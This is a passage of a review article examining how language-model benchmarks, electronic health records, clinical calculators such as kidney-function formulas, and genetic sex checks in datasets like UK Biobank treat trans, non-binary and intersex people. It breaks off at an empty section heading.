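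*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports the original MISGENDERED scores, now of historical interest, as 75.9 percent for "he" and "she", 31.0 percent for "they" and 7.6 percent for neopronouns. Showing the models a few worked examples raised the neopronoun score to between 45 and 65 percent.

Tang and colleagues extended the benchmark and ran it on five newer models in July 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included no worked examples.

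| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-Turbo (Alibaba) | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 |

GPT-4o and Claude had mostly solved this task. Tang and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that leading models still struggle with neopronouns such as "xe".

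DeepSeek's scores need a different explanation. The model failed four times out of five on "he", more likely because it did not answer in the format the test required than because its training data contained too little English. Tang and colleagues suggest the second cause, but the model can write fluent English. With worked examples, which also show the format, its score rose to 77.9 percent on "he" and 92.6 percent on "xe".

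These results also suggest that splitting words into pieces does not prevent a large, well-trained model from using a neopronoun correctly, since Ovalle and colleagues list GPT-4 and Claude among the models that use byte-pair encoding. Splitting probably matters most for small models and for pronouns with very few examples.

### When nobody states the pronouns

Most texts don't explicitly state people's pronouns, so for *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short texts, averaging 66 words. Each text refers to its main character by a name, an occupation, a title or a family term, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. The team, all at Apple, asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the texts as journalism or to make them funnier, then checked whether the rewrites had changed anyone's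 gender.

The models changed the gender of characters called "he" or "she" in under 5 percent of cases. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models were much less reliable and often added a stereotypical gender, making nurses "she" and doctors "he". For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she".

In one text, the writer referred to a Mrs. Thompson as "they". GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation. Gemini changed a neighbour called Mr. Jackson, also "they" in the original, into a family of Jacksons. When a text mentioned that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote "her husband", apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman.

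GPT-4o's score of 98 percent on "they" in the template test is therefore weak evidence of how it treats "they" in ordinary prose. The template gives the answer in the previous sentence, while a rewriting task requires the model to identify the pronoun and keep it without being told that it matters.

The ProText results probably overstate the harm in some cases. Errors were most common with titles and family terms, but "Mrs." and "husband" already indicate a gender, and a human editor might also add "she" to a text about Mrs. Thompson that had no pronouns. Errors with occupations are more clearly mistakes. ProText also leaves out neopronouns, and its rewrites date from April 2025, so they do not cover the chatbots of late 2026.

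### What preference training changes

Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned from web text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate good answers. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Companies use these steps partly to make models less harmful, so one might expect the steps to reduce bias against trans people.

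Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* on 16 versions of Llama and Pythia models, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each model continued 90,000 TANGO prompts in which someone disclosed a gender identity, and a classifier flagged continuations that portrayed the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often negative portrayals occurred for trans, non-binary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

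| Model | Original | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. With both fine-tuning and DPO, the gap grew in three of the four models. Fine-tuning alone produced most of the increase in Llama 13B.

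The team suggests an explanation, which it did not test. The preference data include offensive exchanges meant to teach the model what to refuse. Preference training contrasts the chosen answer with the rejected one. Fine-tuning on the same data uses only the chosen answer, so the model may learn the offensive material instead of the refusal.

They also looked for bias in what DPO had taught the models. For a given sentence, the method's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the sentence is after training than before:

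reward = log [P(sentence after training) ÷ P(sentence before training)]

The team compared insulting sentences about trans or non-binary people with the same sentences about people of binary genders. If training had treated the two groups alike, each version would have received the higher reward about half the time. In seven of eight models, the version about trans or non-binary people received the higher reward significantly more often. The most extreme case was Llama 13B trained with both steps, where this happened 91.5 percent of the time.

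One weakness of the first measure is that the classifier counts hardship as a negative portrayal. In one example, Llama 13B continued a prompt about a bigender person with a story in which the person fears losing their job if their bosses find out. Such a story can be sympathetic, and for some people it is accurate. The reward comparison avoids this problem because its sentences are plainly insulting.

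Neither measure counts pronoun errors. The high scores of GPT-4o and Claude show that a chatbot can use pronouns correctly after such training, but nobody can tell whether the training helped without scores for the same models from before the training.

*Revealed* (Parsons, 2026), an investigation for the news site QueerAF, put 168 questions on trans topics to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Of the 504 answers, 94 percent contained at least one legal or medical term. This criterion was easy to meet, because many of the questions were about healthcare or policy and a single mention of the NHS was enough. A comparison with questions about other groups would make the figure more informative.

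### No test for intersex people

None of the benchmarks described here tests how models treat intersex people, and no published test of this kind seems to exist. *Queer NLP*, by Weber, Wang and colleagues, surveys 86 papers on language technology and LGBTQ people. Its discussion mentions intersex people only as participants in a workshop about how translators should refer to them. The survey may have missed some work because "intersex" was not one of its search terms.

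A pronoun test would not show how a model handles intersex status, because being intersex does not determine a person's pronouns. A more useful test could check whether the model confuses being intersex with being trans or non-binary, as Scotland's census coders first did, and whether its summary of a patient's story keeps facts about the patient's body separate from their gender.

### What templates miss

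About 30 percent of the papers that Weber and colleagues surveyed deal with pronouns, and filling in templates is the most common way of testing language models for bias. Templates take little effort to write, and because only the pronoun changes between items, a tester can attribute a difference in scores to it. But template sentences are unlike most real writing. They usually give each person one fixed set of pronouns, which leaves out people who use both "he" and "they" and people whose pronouns change, as some people's do in GICoref.

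More than three-quarters of the papers studied English. Templates do not transfer easily to languages such as Spanish or German, where nouns and adjectives can also mark gender, so a sentence may misgender someone without using a pronoun. Few of the papers involved queer people in designing or judging the tests.

### Is a pronoun a good stand-in for gender?

Part of the benchmark by Tang and colleagues equates pronouns with gender. The model is given a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must choose "male", "female" or "non-binary". Only "non-binary" counts as correct. This is a reasonable guess, since the question is about the *most likely* identity, but the benchmark scores it as if it were a fact. The same answer key would mark "non-binary" wrong for non-binary people who use "he" or "she".

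Cao and Daumé avoid this by labelling pronouns only as pronouns. They point out that some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere. Some pronouns also don't refer to a particular person. In "Every son loves his parents", "his" only agrees with "son", so a researcher would be wrong to count it as a mention of a man.

How much this matters depends on the use. A researcher testing whether a model respects someone's stated pronouns needs only the pronouns. Counting "she" gives a reasonable rough estimate of how much of a news archive is about women, because most people called "she" are women. But it cannot show how much of the archive is about trans people, for the same reason that FHIBE's pronoun labels cannot give an error rate for them.

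## The sex field in medical records and clinical models

Unlike web pages, medical records have a field for sex, and staff fill it in for nearly every patient. A developer building a model to predict a disease or suggest a dose can therefore use it without collecting more data. However, the meaning of "M" or "F" in that field depends on how the hospital obtained the entry.

### What "M" or "F" can stand for

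Albert and Delano write in *Sex Trouble* (2022) that a field called "sex" may hold a patient's sex assigned at birth, their gender identity, or an administrative category used for billing. Thompson, Kronk and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* (2021) that the field at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago matches the patient's insurance card or driving licence. Neither the patient nor the doctor can edit it afterwards. If a patient arrives unconscious and without documents, the first entry may be a clerk's guess.

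Before hospitals had separate fields for gender identity, many trans patients changed their recorded sex so that doctors would treat them with respect. Whether they could depended on local rules, which also changed over time. The same trans woman might therefore be recorded as "F" at one hospital and "M" at another.

The other codes are no clearer. *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records* (Lau, Antonio and colleagues, 2020) found 21 different lists of permitted values for sex in Canadian health databases. "U" could mean "unknown", "undetermined" or "undifferentiated". If a researcher merges two such databases, a baby whose sex could not be determined may end up in the same category as an adult whose sex nobody recorded. Several lists also grouped intersex and trans people under "other".

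Software often treats the sex field as a description of the patient's organs. Lau and colleagues report that when trans patients change their recorded sex, built-in rules often reject orders for pregnancy tests or prostate screening.

### Three mistakes in medical machine learning

Albert and Delano describe three mistakes that researchers make with this field:

- *Sex/gender slippage* is using the two terms as if they meant the same thing. A 2017 model of suicide risk at Vanderbilt's hospitals listed "gender" as an input, although the hospitals only began collecting gender identity that year. Trans people have a higher risk of suicide, and the model probably could not tell who was trans.
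- *Sex confusion* is failing to work out what the field means in a particular dataset. None of the machine-learning papers on health records that Albert and Delano found explained how the hospitals had collected it.
- *Sex obsession* is assuming that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the relevant fact for most purposes.

Their main example is software that searches records for patients who might benefit from PrEP, medicine that reduces the risk of HIV infection. One such model, mentioned earlier, missed every future case among women. Being recorded as male was one of its six strongest predictors. Its developers suggested that a model for women might suit trans women better, but a hospital that chose patients for that model by recorded sex would leave out every trans woman marked "M". The developers could not check how well their own model worked for trans patients because too few of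 these patients had been diagnosed with HIV.

Albert and Delano argue that neither birth sex nor genital anatomy is enough to predict HIV risk. Sexual practices matter, and testosterone or surgery may change how easily the virus is transmitted. An earlier model, built with data from Fenway Health, a Boston clinic that specialises in LGBTQ care, used 168 variables, none of them binary sex. Its developers did not make clear which variables mattered most, so other hospitals cannot tell what to record instead of binary sex.

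The paper argues from examples and does not measure how much any of the three mistakes changes a model's predictions. An ambiguous column can still improve average accuracy, and "male" evidently helped to predict HIV.

Confusion over the field's meaning also affects models that predict sex. *Beyond Human Perception* describes a model that predicts sex from X-rays of the hand and wrist. Its developers tested it on 44 patients who were trans or had conditions such as Turner's syndrome, and it gave the expected answer for 34. One patient had complete androgen insensitivity, like Sam in the first section. The model predicted "female", which counted as correct because the developers used outward sex as the answer, but would have counted as an error if they had used chromosomes.

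### A kidney estimate for one patient

Doctors often need to know how well a patient's kidneys work before choosing a dose, because the kidneys remove many drugs from the body. They usually estimate this from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

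clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, as (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine). For women, the doctor multiplies the result by 0.85. Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. A 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 scores 100 × 70 ÷ 72, or 97, as a man and 83 as a woman.

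The formula comes from a 1973 study of 249 men and no women, according to *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children*. It uses recorded sex as a proxy for muscle. The factor of 0.85 reflects an assumption that women produce 15 percent less creatinine, mainly because they tend to have less muscle.

Experts no longer recommend the formula for routine use, but *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* notes that drug labels still rely on it. The difference between 97 and 83 would rarely affect treatment, but a similar gap can matter near a cut-off. *Transgender Person and Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* gives 60 as the minimum clearance for Truvada, a PrEP drug. If the patient above had a creatinine level of 1.5, the formula would give 65 for a man and 55 for a woman, so the patient would qualify for the drug only if the record listed them as male.

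### Which value suits a trans man on testosterone?

Suppose the 40-year-old is a trans man whose creatinine was 0.85 before he started testosterone. The formula for women gave him a clearance of 97. Some months later he has more muscle and his creatinine is 1.0, but his weight and kidneys have not changed. The formula for women now gives 83, as if he had lost a seventh of his kidney function. The formula for men gives 97, which matches his result from before testosterone.

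If he had changed his marker to "M" without taking testosterone, his creatinine would still be 0.85 and the formula for men would give 114, about 18 percent too high. A doctor who relied on that result might prescribe too high a dose of a drug. In this example, the right version of the formula depends on his muscle mass, which can't be read from his identity or his birth certificate.

Studies of real patients broadly fit this picture. Tienforti, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function*, combined 20 studies of people assigned female at birth who took testosterone. Three of the studies estimated kidney function with CKD-EPI, a newer equation that also depends on sex. After 12 months, the estimate had fallen by an average of 17.2 units with the female version and 0.6 with the male version. Blood urea nitrogen, another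 marker of kidney function, had not changed significantly. The team concluded that the fall probably came from added muscle. They also write that the female version may overestimate kidney function, but this is hard to reconcile with the equation, which gives women a lower result than men for the same creatinine level.

A more direct test is to give people a substance that the kidneys filter out and measure how quickly it leaves the blood. Van Eeghen, Pyle and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling mechanisms underlying kidney function changes during sex hormone therapy*. In 21 people who took testosterone for three months, fat-free mass rose by 9.7 percent. Their measured kidney function fell by 2.5 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. In 23 people starting feminising hormones, kidney function rose by 3.6 percent, so hormones may have a small real effect on the kidneys as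 well as on muscle. The testosterone group also had higher levels of two markers of kidney injury, so three months of stable filtration does not rule out an effect on the kidneys.

For a trans man, the male value is probably closer if he has taken testosterone long enough to gain muscle, and the female value if he has not taken it. The evidence is limited because most people in these studies were young and had healthy kidneys, while the choice matters most for patients whose kidneys work poorly.

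Specialists have not agreed on a rule, and the abstract of *A Holistic Framework for the Evaluation of Kidney Function* calls the right choice "unknown". Tienforti and colleagues cite one proposal to average the two results, which would give 90 in the first example, and another to use the patient's gender identity after six months of hormone therapy.

Doctors can sometimes avoid the choice by measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, which depends much less on muscle than creatinine does. But the test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it, as *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* points out. Hormones may also affect cystatin C. *Embracing sex-specific differences in engineered kidney models for enhanced biological understanding* cites a study in which masculinising treatment lowered estimates based on cystatin C by about 6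 units.

In *Response to “Assessment of Renal Function in Transgender Patients With Kidney Disease”*, Collister, Saad and colleagues (2021) recommend measuring kidney function directly when a decision requires precision, though they accept that this is not feasible at every visit. Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, describes a study that will measure kidney function before hormone treatment and 12 months after treatment starts. The study was due to begin in September 2026 and finish two years later.

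### Sex in online medical calculators

Many doctors work out such formulas with MDCalc, a website of medical calculators. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed the site in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*. Of its 821 tools in May 2025, 84 asked for sex or gender, and all 84 offered only two answers. The team rated 28 of these tools as having a high potential impact on patients and 43 as having a medium one.

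Sixteen of the 84 tools had a field whose label did not match its answer options. Fifteen had a "gender" field with the options "male" and "female", and one had a "sex" field with the options "man" and "woman". One of the sixteen estimates how far to insert a breathing tube, which depends on the patient's body size, not their gender identity.

This count probably understates the problem, because a tool with a "sex" field and the options "male" and "female" passed the team's test even if the original researchers had copied the values from insurance cards. The team could check how the original study had obtained sex or gender for 70 tools. Fifty-five studies had taken it from health records and only 13 from patients' own answers.

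Deb and colleagues recommend that developers define the sex field clearly and use the same definition in the original study and the finished tool. They did not assess whether the tools explain what to enter for a trans or intersex patient, and they propose no rule of their own. They did not test whether a wrong entry changes treatment.

Developers can sometimes remove the sex field. European heart specialists removed it in 2024 from a score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, because being female mainly changes the effect of other risk factors. Kidney specialists dropped race from a newer version of CKD-EPI, but that version still requires a sex. Yale New Haven Health's *gender diverse kidney function test* describes the older version's adjustment for race as inaccurate and racially biased.

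### How often records contradict themselves

Some records have contradictory entries because of simple mistakes. Cai, DeBerardinis and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating electronic health record accuracy by examination of sex incongruent conditions*, looked for such mistakes in All of Us, a large US health research programme. They kept only participants whose answers about birth sex and gender matched, so everyone in the sample was cisgender by their own account. They then compared birth sex with 167 diagnoses that normally occur in only one sex.

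Of the participants with at least one of these diagnoses, 0.86 percent had one that contradicted their sex. For example, 209 men had a pregnancy-related entry. Genetic sex matched the survey answer for all 978 affected people with genetic data, so the errors were almost certainly in the diagnoses.

Thompson and colleagues examined the records of 49,314 patients who came to Rush without a planned admission in 2020. The hospital's records had fields for legal sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. In nine records, the three entries made no sense together. Four patients, for instance, had "female" as their legal sex but "male" in the other two fields. The researchers read all nine files and concluded that six of the patients were cisgender and three were trans.

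One of the six was a cisgender woman whose file listed her husband's first name as her preferred name. She also took a medicine that trans women often use. The researchers suspect that a staff member misread these clues and changed her entries.

A record can also be consistent but leave out something important. A patient whom the researchers call Doe had "male" in all three fields but had undergone feminising surgery and took oestrogen. They counted Doe as cisgender because Doe seemed to want the hospital to use that category. This respects Doe's wishes, but software that estimates kidney function from the sex field would not account for the oestrogen.

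The hospital introduced further errors when it transferred data to a new form. Forty-one patients had a gender identity, such as "transgender", listed as their sexual orientation. The researchers checked four of these files and found a valid orientation, such as "lesbian", elsewhere in three of them. A study of gay patients that used the transferred field would have misclassified these patients.

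### Finding trans patients by algorithm

At Rush, 76 percent of the gender identity fields were empty. Researchers who want to study trans patients' health often try to identify them from the rest of the record. Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues (2025), in *When algorithms infer gender*, reviewed 20 studies that did this. Nineteen used fixed rules, which generally combined some of these steps:

1. Search for diagnosis codes such as "gender identity disorder", or for words such as "transgender" in doctors' notes.
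2. Look for indirect signs, such as a hormone prescription or operation that does not fit the recorded sex, or a mismatch between the sex and gender fields.
3. Flag the patients who meet the chosen criteria.

Most of the teams tested their method by having someone read patients' files. One method classified all 100 patients correctly on this test. But if a trans man has never told a doctor that he is trans, neither the algorithm nor the person reading his file will identify him as trans. Eleven of the 20 studies also checked only the patients whom the algorithm had flagged, so they could not show how many it had missed.

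Two studies compared the results with what patients had said about themselves.

| Where | Trans patients found (%) | Flagged patients who were trans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fenway Health | 87 | 89 |
| Veterans Health Administration | 34 | 48 |

Patients often go to Fenway for gender-related care, so their records contain many of the signs an algorithm needs. The method for veterans used only diagnosis codes. Some veterans may also have hidden their identity on the form but not from their doctor, in which case the algorithm was right more often than the table shows.

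The algorithms tend to miss people who have not sought hormones or surgery, cannot afford them, or avoid doctors. They are especially likely to miss non-binary people, because many of the rules look for a transition from one sex to the other. One algorithm was also less accurate for Hispanic patients. Another would have identified only 0.003 percent of patients in a cancer database as trans, far below any plausible figure.

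Contradictory records are a particularly poor way to identify trans patients. In a Boston hospital system, every patient flagged only because the sex and gender fields disagreed was cisgender. When Cai and colleagues added trans and non-binary participants back into the All of Us data, about 88 percent of the people with a diagnosis that contradicted their birth sex were still cisgender. Trans people are so few that even a low rate of clerical error among everyone else can produce most of the contradictions.

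These errors can affect medical advice. A study of insurance claims used diagnosis codes to identify trans women and linked hormone treatment to more aggressive prostate cancer. Critics noted that only 31.5 percent of the people it identified as trans women had a record of hormone treatment, compared with 71 percent in similar data. Many may have been cisgender men with another condition, so the study is weak evidence for restricting hormones.

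### Why a list of trans patients is dangerous

An algorithm can label someone as trans even if that person has told only one doctor, or takes hormones and has told nobody. Gronsbell and colleagues warn that such algorithms can be used for surveillance and can make discrimination worse. They point to attempts to obtain trans patients' health records. As with the video datasets, removing names gives only limited protection.

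One team excluded patients who had chosen not to disclose their gender. This respects recorded refusals, but it does not help patients who were never asked.

The research could still help hospitals plan their services. For example, 14 percent of the trans patients whom one algorithm identified at Vanderbilt were living with HIV. Gronsbell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should concentrate on better ways of asking people. Asking will not produce a complete count either, since 24 percent of respondents to the 2022 US Trans Survey had not told their healthcare providers about their gender. But asking lets patients decide who knows, which is a good reason to prefer it for routine records.

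### Recording the clinically relevant fact

Like interACT, Albert and Delano recommend recording which organs a patient has. They also recommend recording hormone levels where relevant. This would help cisgender patients too, because women before and after menopause all have "F" in their records but have very different oestrogen levels.

Laboratories and hospitals also need a way to send this information to each other. HL7, an international organisation that sets formats for exchanging health data, addresses this in its Gender Harmony project. The project's model separates gender identity, name and pronouns from any sex or gender copied from a document. It also includes a "sex parameter for clinical use", earlier called "sex for clinical use", which the recipient uses to choose the right settings or normal ranges for a patient.

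The parameter can be "female-typical", "male-typical", "specified" or "unknown". "Specified" means the doctor has given separate instructions because neither typical range fits. The value can differ between tests. For the trans man in the kidney example, a doctor could choose "male-typical" for the estimate of kidney function and "female-typical" for a scan of his uterus.

The parameter lets a doctor send the choice to a laboratory, but the doctor still has to make it, and there is little evidence to guide that choice for kidney function. A machine-learning developer could also mistake the parameter for a new sex column. It describes how to interpret a particular test, so one patient can correctly have two different values on the same day.

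### A blood test refused

Hospitals and laboratories often cannot proceed unless a patient's sex is recorded as M or F. At Yale New Haven Health, the record system produced no estimate of kidney function for a patient whose record had neither.

In 2019, a similar requirement prevented a non-binary patient in British Columbia from having a blood test. The Advocate's *A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork. Lab staff demanded a gender they weren’t* (2026) reports that staff at the laboratory company LifeLabs told Noa Moses to choose "male" or "female". They questioned Moses where other patients could hear, then tried to reach Moses's doctor to ask which marker to use. When they could not, they refused to draw blood until Moses chose.

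In a decision reported in November 2026, the province's human rights tribunal found that LifeLabs and a subsidiary had discriminated against Moses and two other trans or non-binary patients. It awarded the three a total of 32,000 Canadian dollars for injury to their dignity, plus compensation for lost wages and the cost of expert evidence.

Staff do not need to know a patient's sex to draw blood. The laboratory may need a normal range to interpret the result, but Moses's doctor could have specified one in a separate field on the order form. Staff would then have had no reason to ask Moses about gender.

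### Cost and missing data

An organ inventory takes time to complete, and someone has to update it after every relevant operation. Even simpler information is often missing from medical records. Gronsbell and colleagues cite a study of 1.5 million patients at Mass General Brigham in which only 20 percent of records included gender identity or sex assigned at birth. In Ontario, fewer than 1 percent of nearly 400,000 primary care records included gender identity. Governments can require software to have these fields without requiring anyone to fill them in.

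A model cannot learn much from a nearly empty column, and the few patients with an entry may differ from everyone else. Deb and colleagues therefore argue that developers should add details about anatomy or hormones only if those details improve predictions and hospitals collect them routinely. They also warn that extra answer options can make a tool's predictions less certain if the original study included few people who would choose them.

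These are good reasons not to demand a full inventory for every patient. But a hospital can start with decisions that depend on the missing information, which is often already in its prescriptions, operation notes and hormone tests. The sex field can remain the default for other patients, provided that a doctor can override it. Software must also treat an empty organ field as "unknown", because patients will miss screening if a blank is taken to mean that the organ is absent.

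Albert and Delano suggest matching the level of scrutiny to how a model is used. A study of old records needs the least if it will not guide treatment. A model used to inform a doctor's decisions needs more, and one that acts without a doctor's review needs the most. This would direct the extra effort to the systems most likely to harm someone.

The sex field is also less complete than it looks. It is almost always filled in, partly because some systems require an entry before the user can continue. If Moses had given in and chosen a letter, a developer would have seen a complete record with no sign that the answer was forced.

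Developers who have only old records cannot recover information that nobody recorded, but they can report who filled in the sex field and from which document. They can also test whether their model works worse for patients whose hormone prescriptions do not fit their recorded sex marker. The drawback of this test is that the hospital must create a list of patients who are probably trans.

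## Genetic datasets that remove people whose recorded sex and chromosomes disagree

Genetic researchers can check a person's recorded sex against the sex chromosomes in their DNA sample, whereas hospitals rarely have anything to check it against. Researchers do this mainly to find mixed-up samples, and when the chromosomes do not match the record, they usually drop the person from the study. Some of the people they drop are transgender or intersex people whose data contain no mistake.

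### How the check works

Researchers typically read each participant's DNA at hundreds of thousands of markers, places where people commonly differ. Someone with two X chromosomes can have two different versions of an X marker, while someone with one X has only one version, which the software treats as two identical copies.

PLINK, a free program for analysing genetic data, uses this difference to estimate sex. PLINK's *Introduction, downloads*, the manual for version 1.9, gives the formula for a statistic called F:

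F = (observed identical markers − expected identical markers) ÷ (total markers − expected identical markers)

The expected number of identical markers depends on how common each version is. Suppose a study uses 1,000 markers on the X, and the expected number for someone with two X chromosomes is 650. In a person with one X, all 1,000 count as identical, so F is 350 ÷ 350, or 1. For a woman with 685 identical markers, F is (685 − 650) ÷ 350, or 0.1. By default, PLINK 1.9 classifies people with values below 0.2 as female and those with values above 0.8 as male.

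A woman with 790 identical markers has an F of 0.4, which is in neither the male nor the female range. GXwasR, a package that runs the same test, labels both in-between values and mismatches "PROBLEM", according to its *SexCheck* documentation. She could therefore fail the check even though nothing contradicts her recorded sex.

A woman's F may be high because her parents are related, or because few participants share her ancestry, which makes the expected number wrong for her. PLINK's manual recommends checking such groups separately. It also reports that some women in a public collection, the 1000 Genomes Project, had values above 0.8, which the default thresholds classify as male. The value for one woman was just under 0.88. After the developers removed markers that largely duplicated each other, the highest value for a woman fell to 0.66, still far above the default female cutoff of 0.2.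 The manual therefore advises researchers to plot the values and set the thresholds in the gap between the male and female clusters.

PLINK's developer, Chang (2022), wrote on a user forum that the 0.2 default dates from about 2007 and is inappropriate for many datasets. According to its manual, PLINK 2.0 has dropped both defaults and can also use markers on the Y chromosome. But Y markers have a problem too, because many older men have lost the Y chromosome from some of their blood cells, as freeseek (2015) points out in another forum post, *On gender calling*.

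PLINK can also replace the recorded sex with its estimate. This keeps the person in the study, but anyone who receives only the new file cannot tell that the two disagreed.

### Who fails the check

Some mismatches come from mistakes, such as a laboratory swapping two tubes or a clerk typing the wrong letter. Others occur even when the records are correct. For example, after a bone marrow transplant from a female donor, a man's blood may contain her DNA. The table shows how the X chromosome test would normally treat the correct records of some transgender people and people with variations of sex characteristics.

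| Person | Recorded sex | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman, XY | Female | 1 | Mismatch |
| Trans woman, XY | Male | 1 | Pass |
| Woman with complete androgen insensitivity, XY | Female | 1 | Mismatch |
| Woman with a single X | Female | 1 | Mismatch |
| Man with XXY | Male | About 0 | Mismatch |
| Man with XYY | Male | 1 | Pass |
| Woman with XXX | Female | About 0 | Pass |
| Woman with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, XX | Female | About 0 | Pass |

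A man with XXY fails the test because he has two X chromosomes. If the researcher requires the X and Y results to agree, PLINK 2.0 assigns him no sex, since his X markers look female and his Y markers look male. A man with XYY has one X, so the test does not flag him.

Congenital adrenal hyperplasia is a condition in which the adrenal glands can produce high levels of male-typical hormones before birth. A girl with the condition may be born with genitals that look partly male, but her chromosomes match a female record. The test detects a disagreement between chromosomes and paperwork, which many intersex people do not have. The number of mismatches is therefore no guide to how many participants are intersex. (Surveys that ask people directly can have the opposite problem, because false positives may outnumber the intersex respondents.)

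The test also misses many of the mistakes it is meant to find. If a laboratory swaps the samples of two women, both samples still match their recorded sex. In a study with similar numbers of men and women, about half of random swaps are between people of the same sex, so the test cannot detect them.

### The counts in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a health study of about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 when they joined. Its genetic data include a sex estimate based on the signal strength of X and Y markers rather than on PLINK's F. Signal strength also shows roughly how many X and Y chromosomes a person has, so it can reveal XYY and XXX.

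Bycroft, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *The UK Biobank resource with deep phenotyping and genomic data*, reported that recorded sex and genetically estimated sex did not match for 378 of 488,377 participants (about 0.08 percent). They also found 652 people (0.134 percent) whose sex chromosomes were probably neither XX nor XY. They expected some mismatches to come from transgender and intersex participants, so they left everyone in the released data and let other researchers decide whom to exclude. But in their own study of the genetics of height, they kept only people whose recorded and estimated sex matched.

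Ackley, Zimmerman and Flatt (2023), in *Discordance in chromosomal and self-reported sex in the UK Biobank*, looked for the causes. The recorded sex came from the National Health Service, though some participants had updated it, so the column could hold either birth sex or gender. The team set aside about 700 people with unusual numbers of sex chromosomes, which left about 200 mismatches. They then searched these participants' health records and questionnaires for an explanation:

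| Possible explanation | Share of mismatches (%) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis of gender dysphoria | 29 |
| Diagnosis of a possible intersex condition | 4 |
| XY chromosomes and use of the contraceptive pill or hormone replacement therapy | 63 |
| At least one of these | 71 |

Only about 3 percent of the mismatched samples showed signs of poor-quality genotyping, and none of those were among the 71 percent. Ackley and colleagues think 71 percent is probably a minimum, because some trans people have no relevant medical record.

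The hormone evidence is too weak to support that minimum. If a laboratory swapped the samples of a man and a cisgender woman, her file would show XY chromosomes. It might well also show use of the pill or hormone replacement therapy, since many women her age have taken one or the other. The two kinds of diagnosis are better evidence, but they cover at most 33 percent of the mismatches.

In UK Biobank, 73 percent of the people with a mismatch had XY chromosomes and a female record, while 27 percent had XX chromosomes and a male record. Swapping a man's sample with a woman's creates one mismatch of each kind, so two-way swaps could explain at most 54 percent of the total. Typing errors should also go in both directions. People with a mismatch were on average about two years younger than other participants. Random errors would not produce this age difference, but a higher share of openly trans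 people in younger generations would. Together, these figures suggest that a large share of the mismatches, perhaps half or more, were not mistakes.

Mismatches also do not reveal every trans participant. Of the 63,190 people surveyed about their gender in a Dutch study, *Mapping diversity in gender identity and gender roles across sex and age*, 32 were trans men or women and 34 were non-binary, together about one in 1,000. In UK Biobank, about one participant in 2,400 had a mismatch. Many non-binary people have a recorded sex that matches their chromosomes, so a genetic test cannot identify them.

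### Men who do not know they have an extra chromosome

Researchers often remove people with unusual numbers of sex chromosomes in the same step. Many of these people do not know this about themselves. In *Detection and characterization of male sex chromosome abnormalities in the UK Biobank* (2022), Zhao, Gardner and colleagues examined data from 207,067 men of European ancestry and found 213 with XXY (Klinefelter syndrome) and 143 with XYY. Only 49 of the men with XXY and one of those with XYY had a diagnosis in their medical records or had reported one. DNA sequencing was available for 116 of the 356 men with XXY or XYY and confirmed the result every time.

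Blood clots in the veins were 6.4 times as common in men with XXY chromosomes as in other men, and 7.4 times as common in men with XYY. Type 2 diabetes was about three times as common in both groups.

The pattern also appears in the United States, where *Prevalence, Morbidity, and Mortality of Men With Sex Chromosome Aneuploidy*, a study of 595,612 veterans, found an extra X or Y chromosome in one man in 370. Doctors had diagnosed only 14.2 percent of these men by the age of 60. *Mosaic Turner syndrome shows reduced penetrance in an adult population study* examined 244,848 women in UK Biobank and identified 110 with an extra X and 216 who seemed to have only one X in some or all of their cells.

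Earlier research on sex chromosome trisomies relied on diagnosed patients, whose symptoms had brought them to a doctor. *Prevalence and disease risks for male and female sex chromosome trisomies*, which used data from 1.5 million people in three biobanks, warns that leaving out undiagnosed people biases what researchers learn about these conditions. Researchers can use biobank data to correct this bias, but only if they don't remove the undiagnosed participants first.

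### The case for removal

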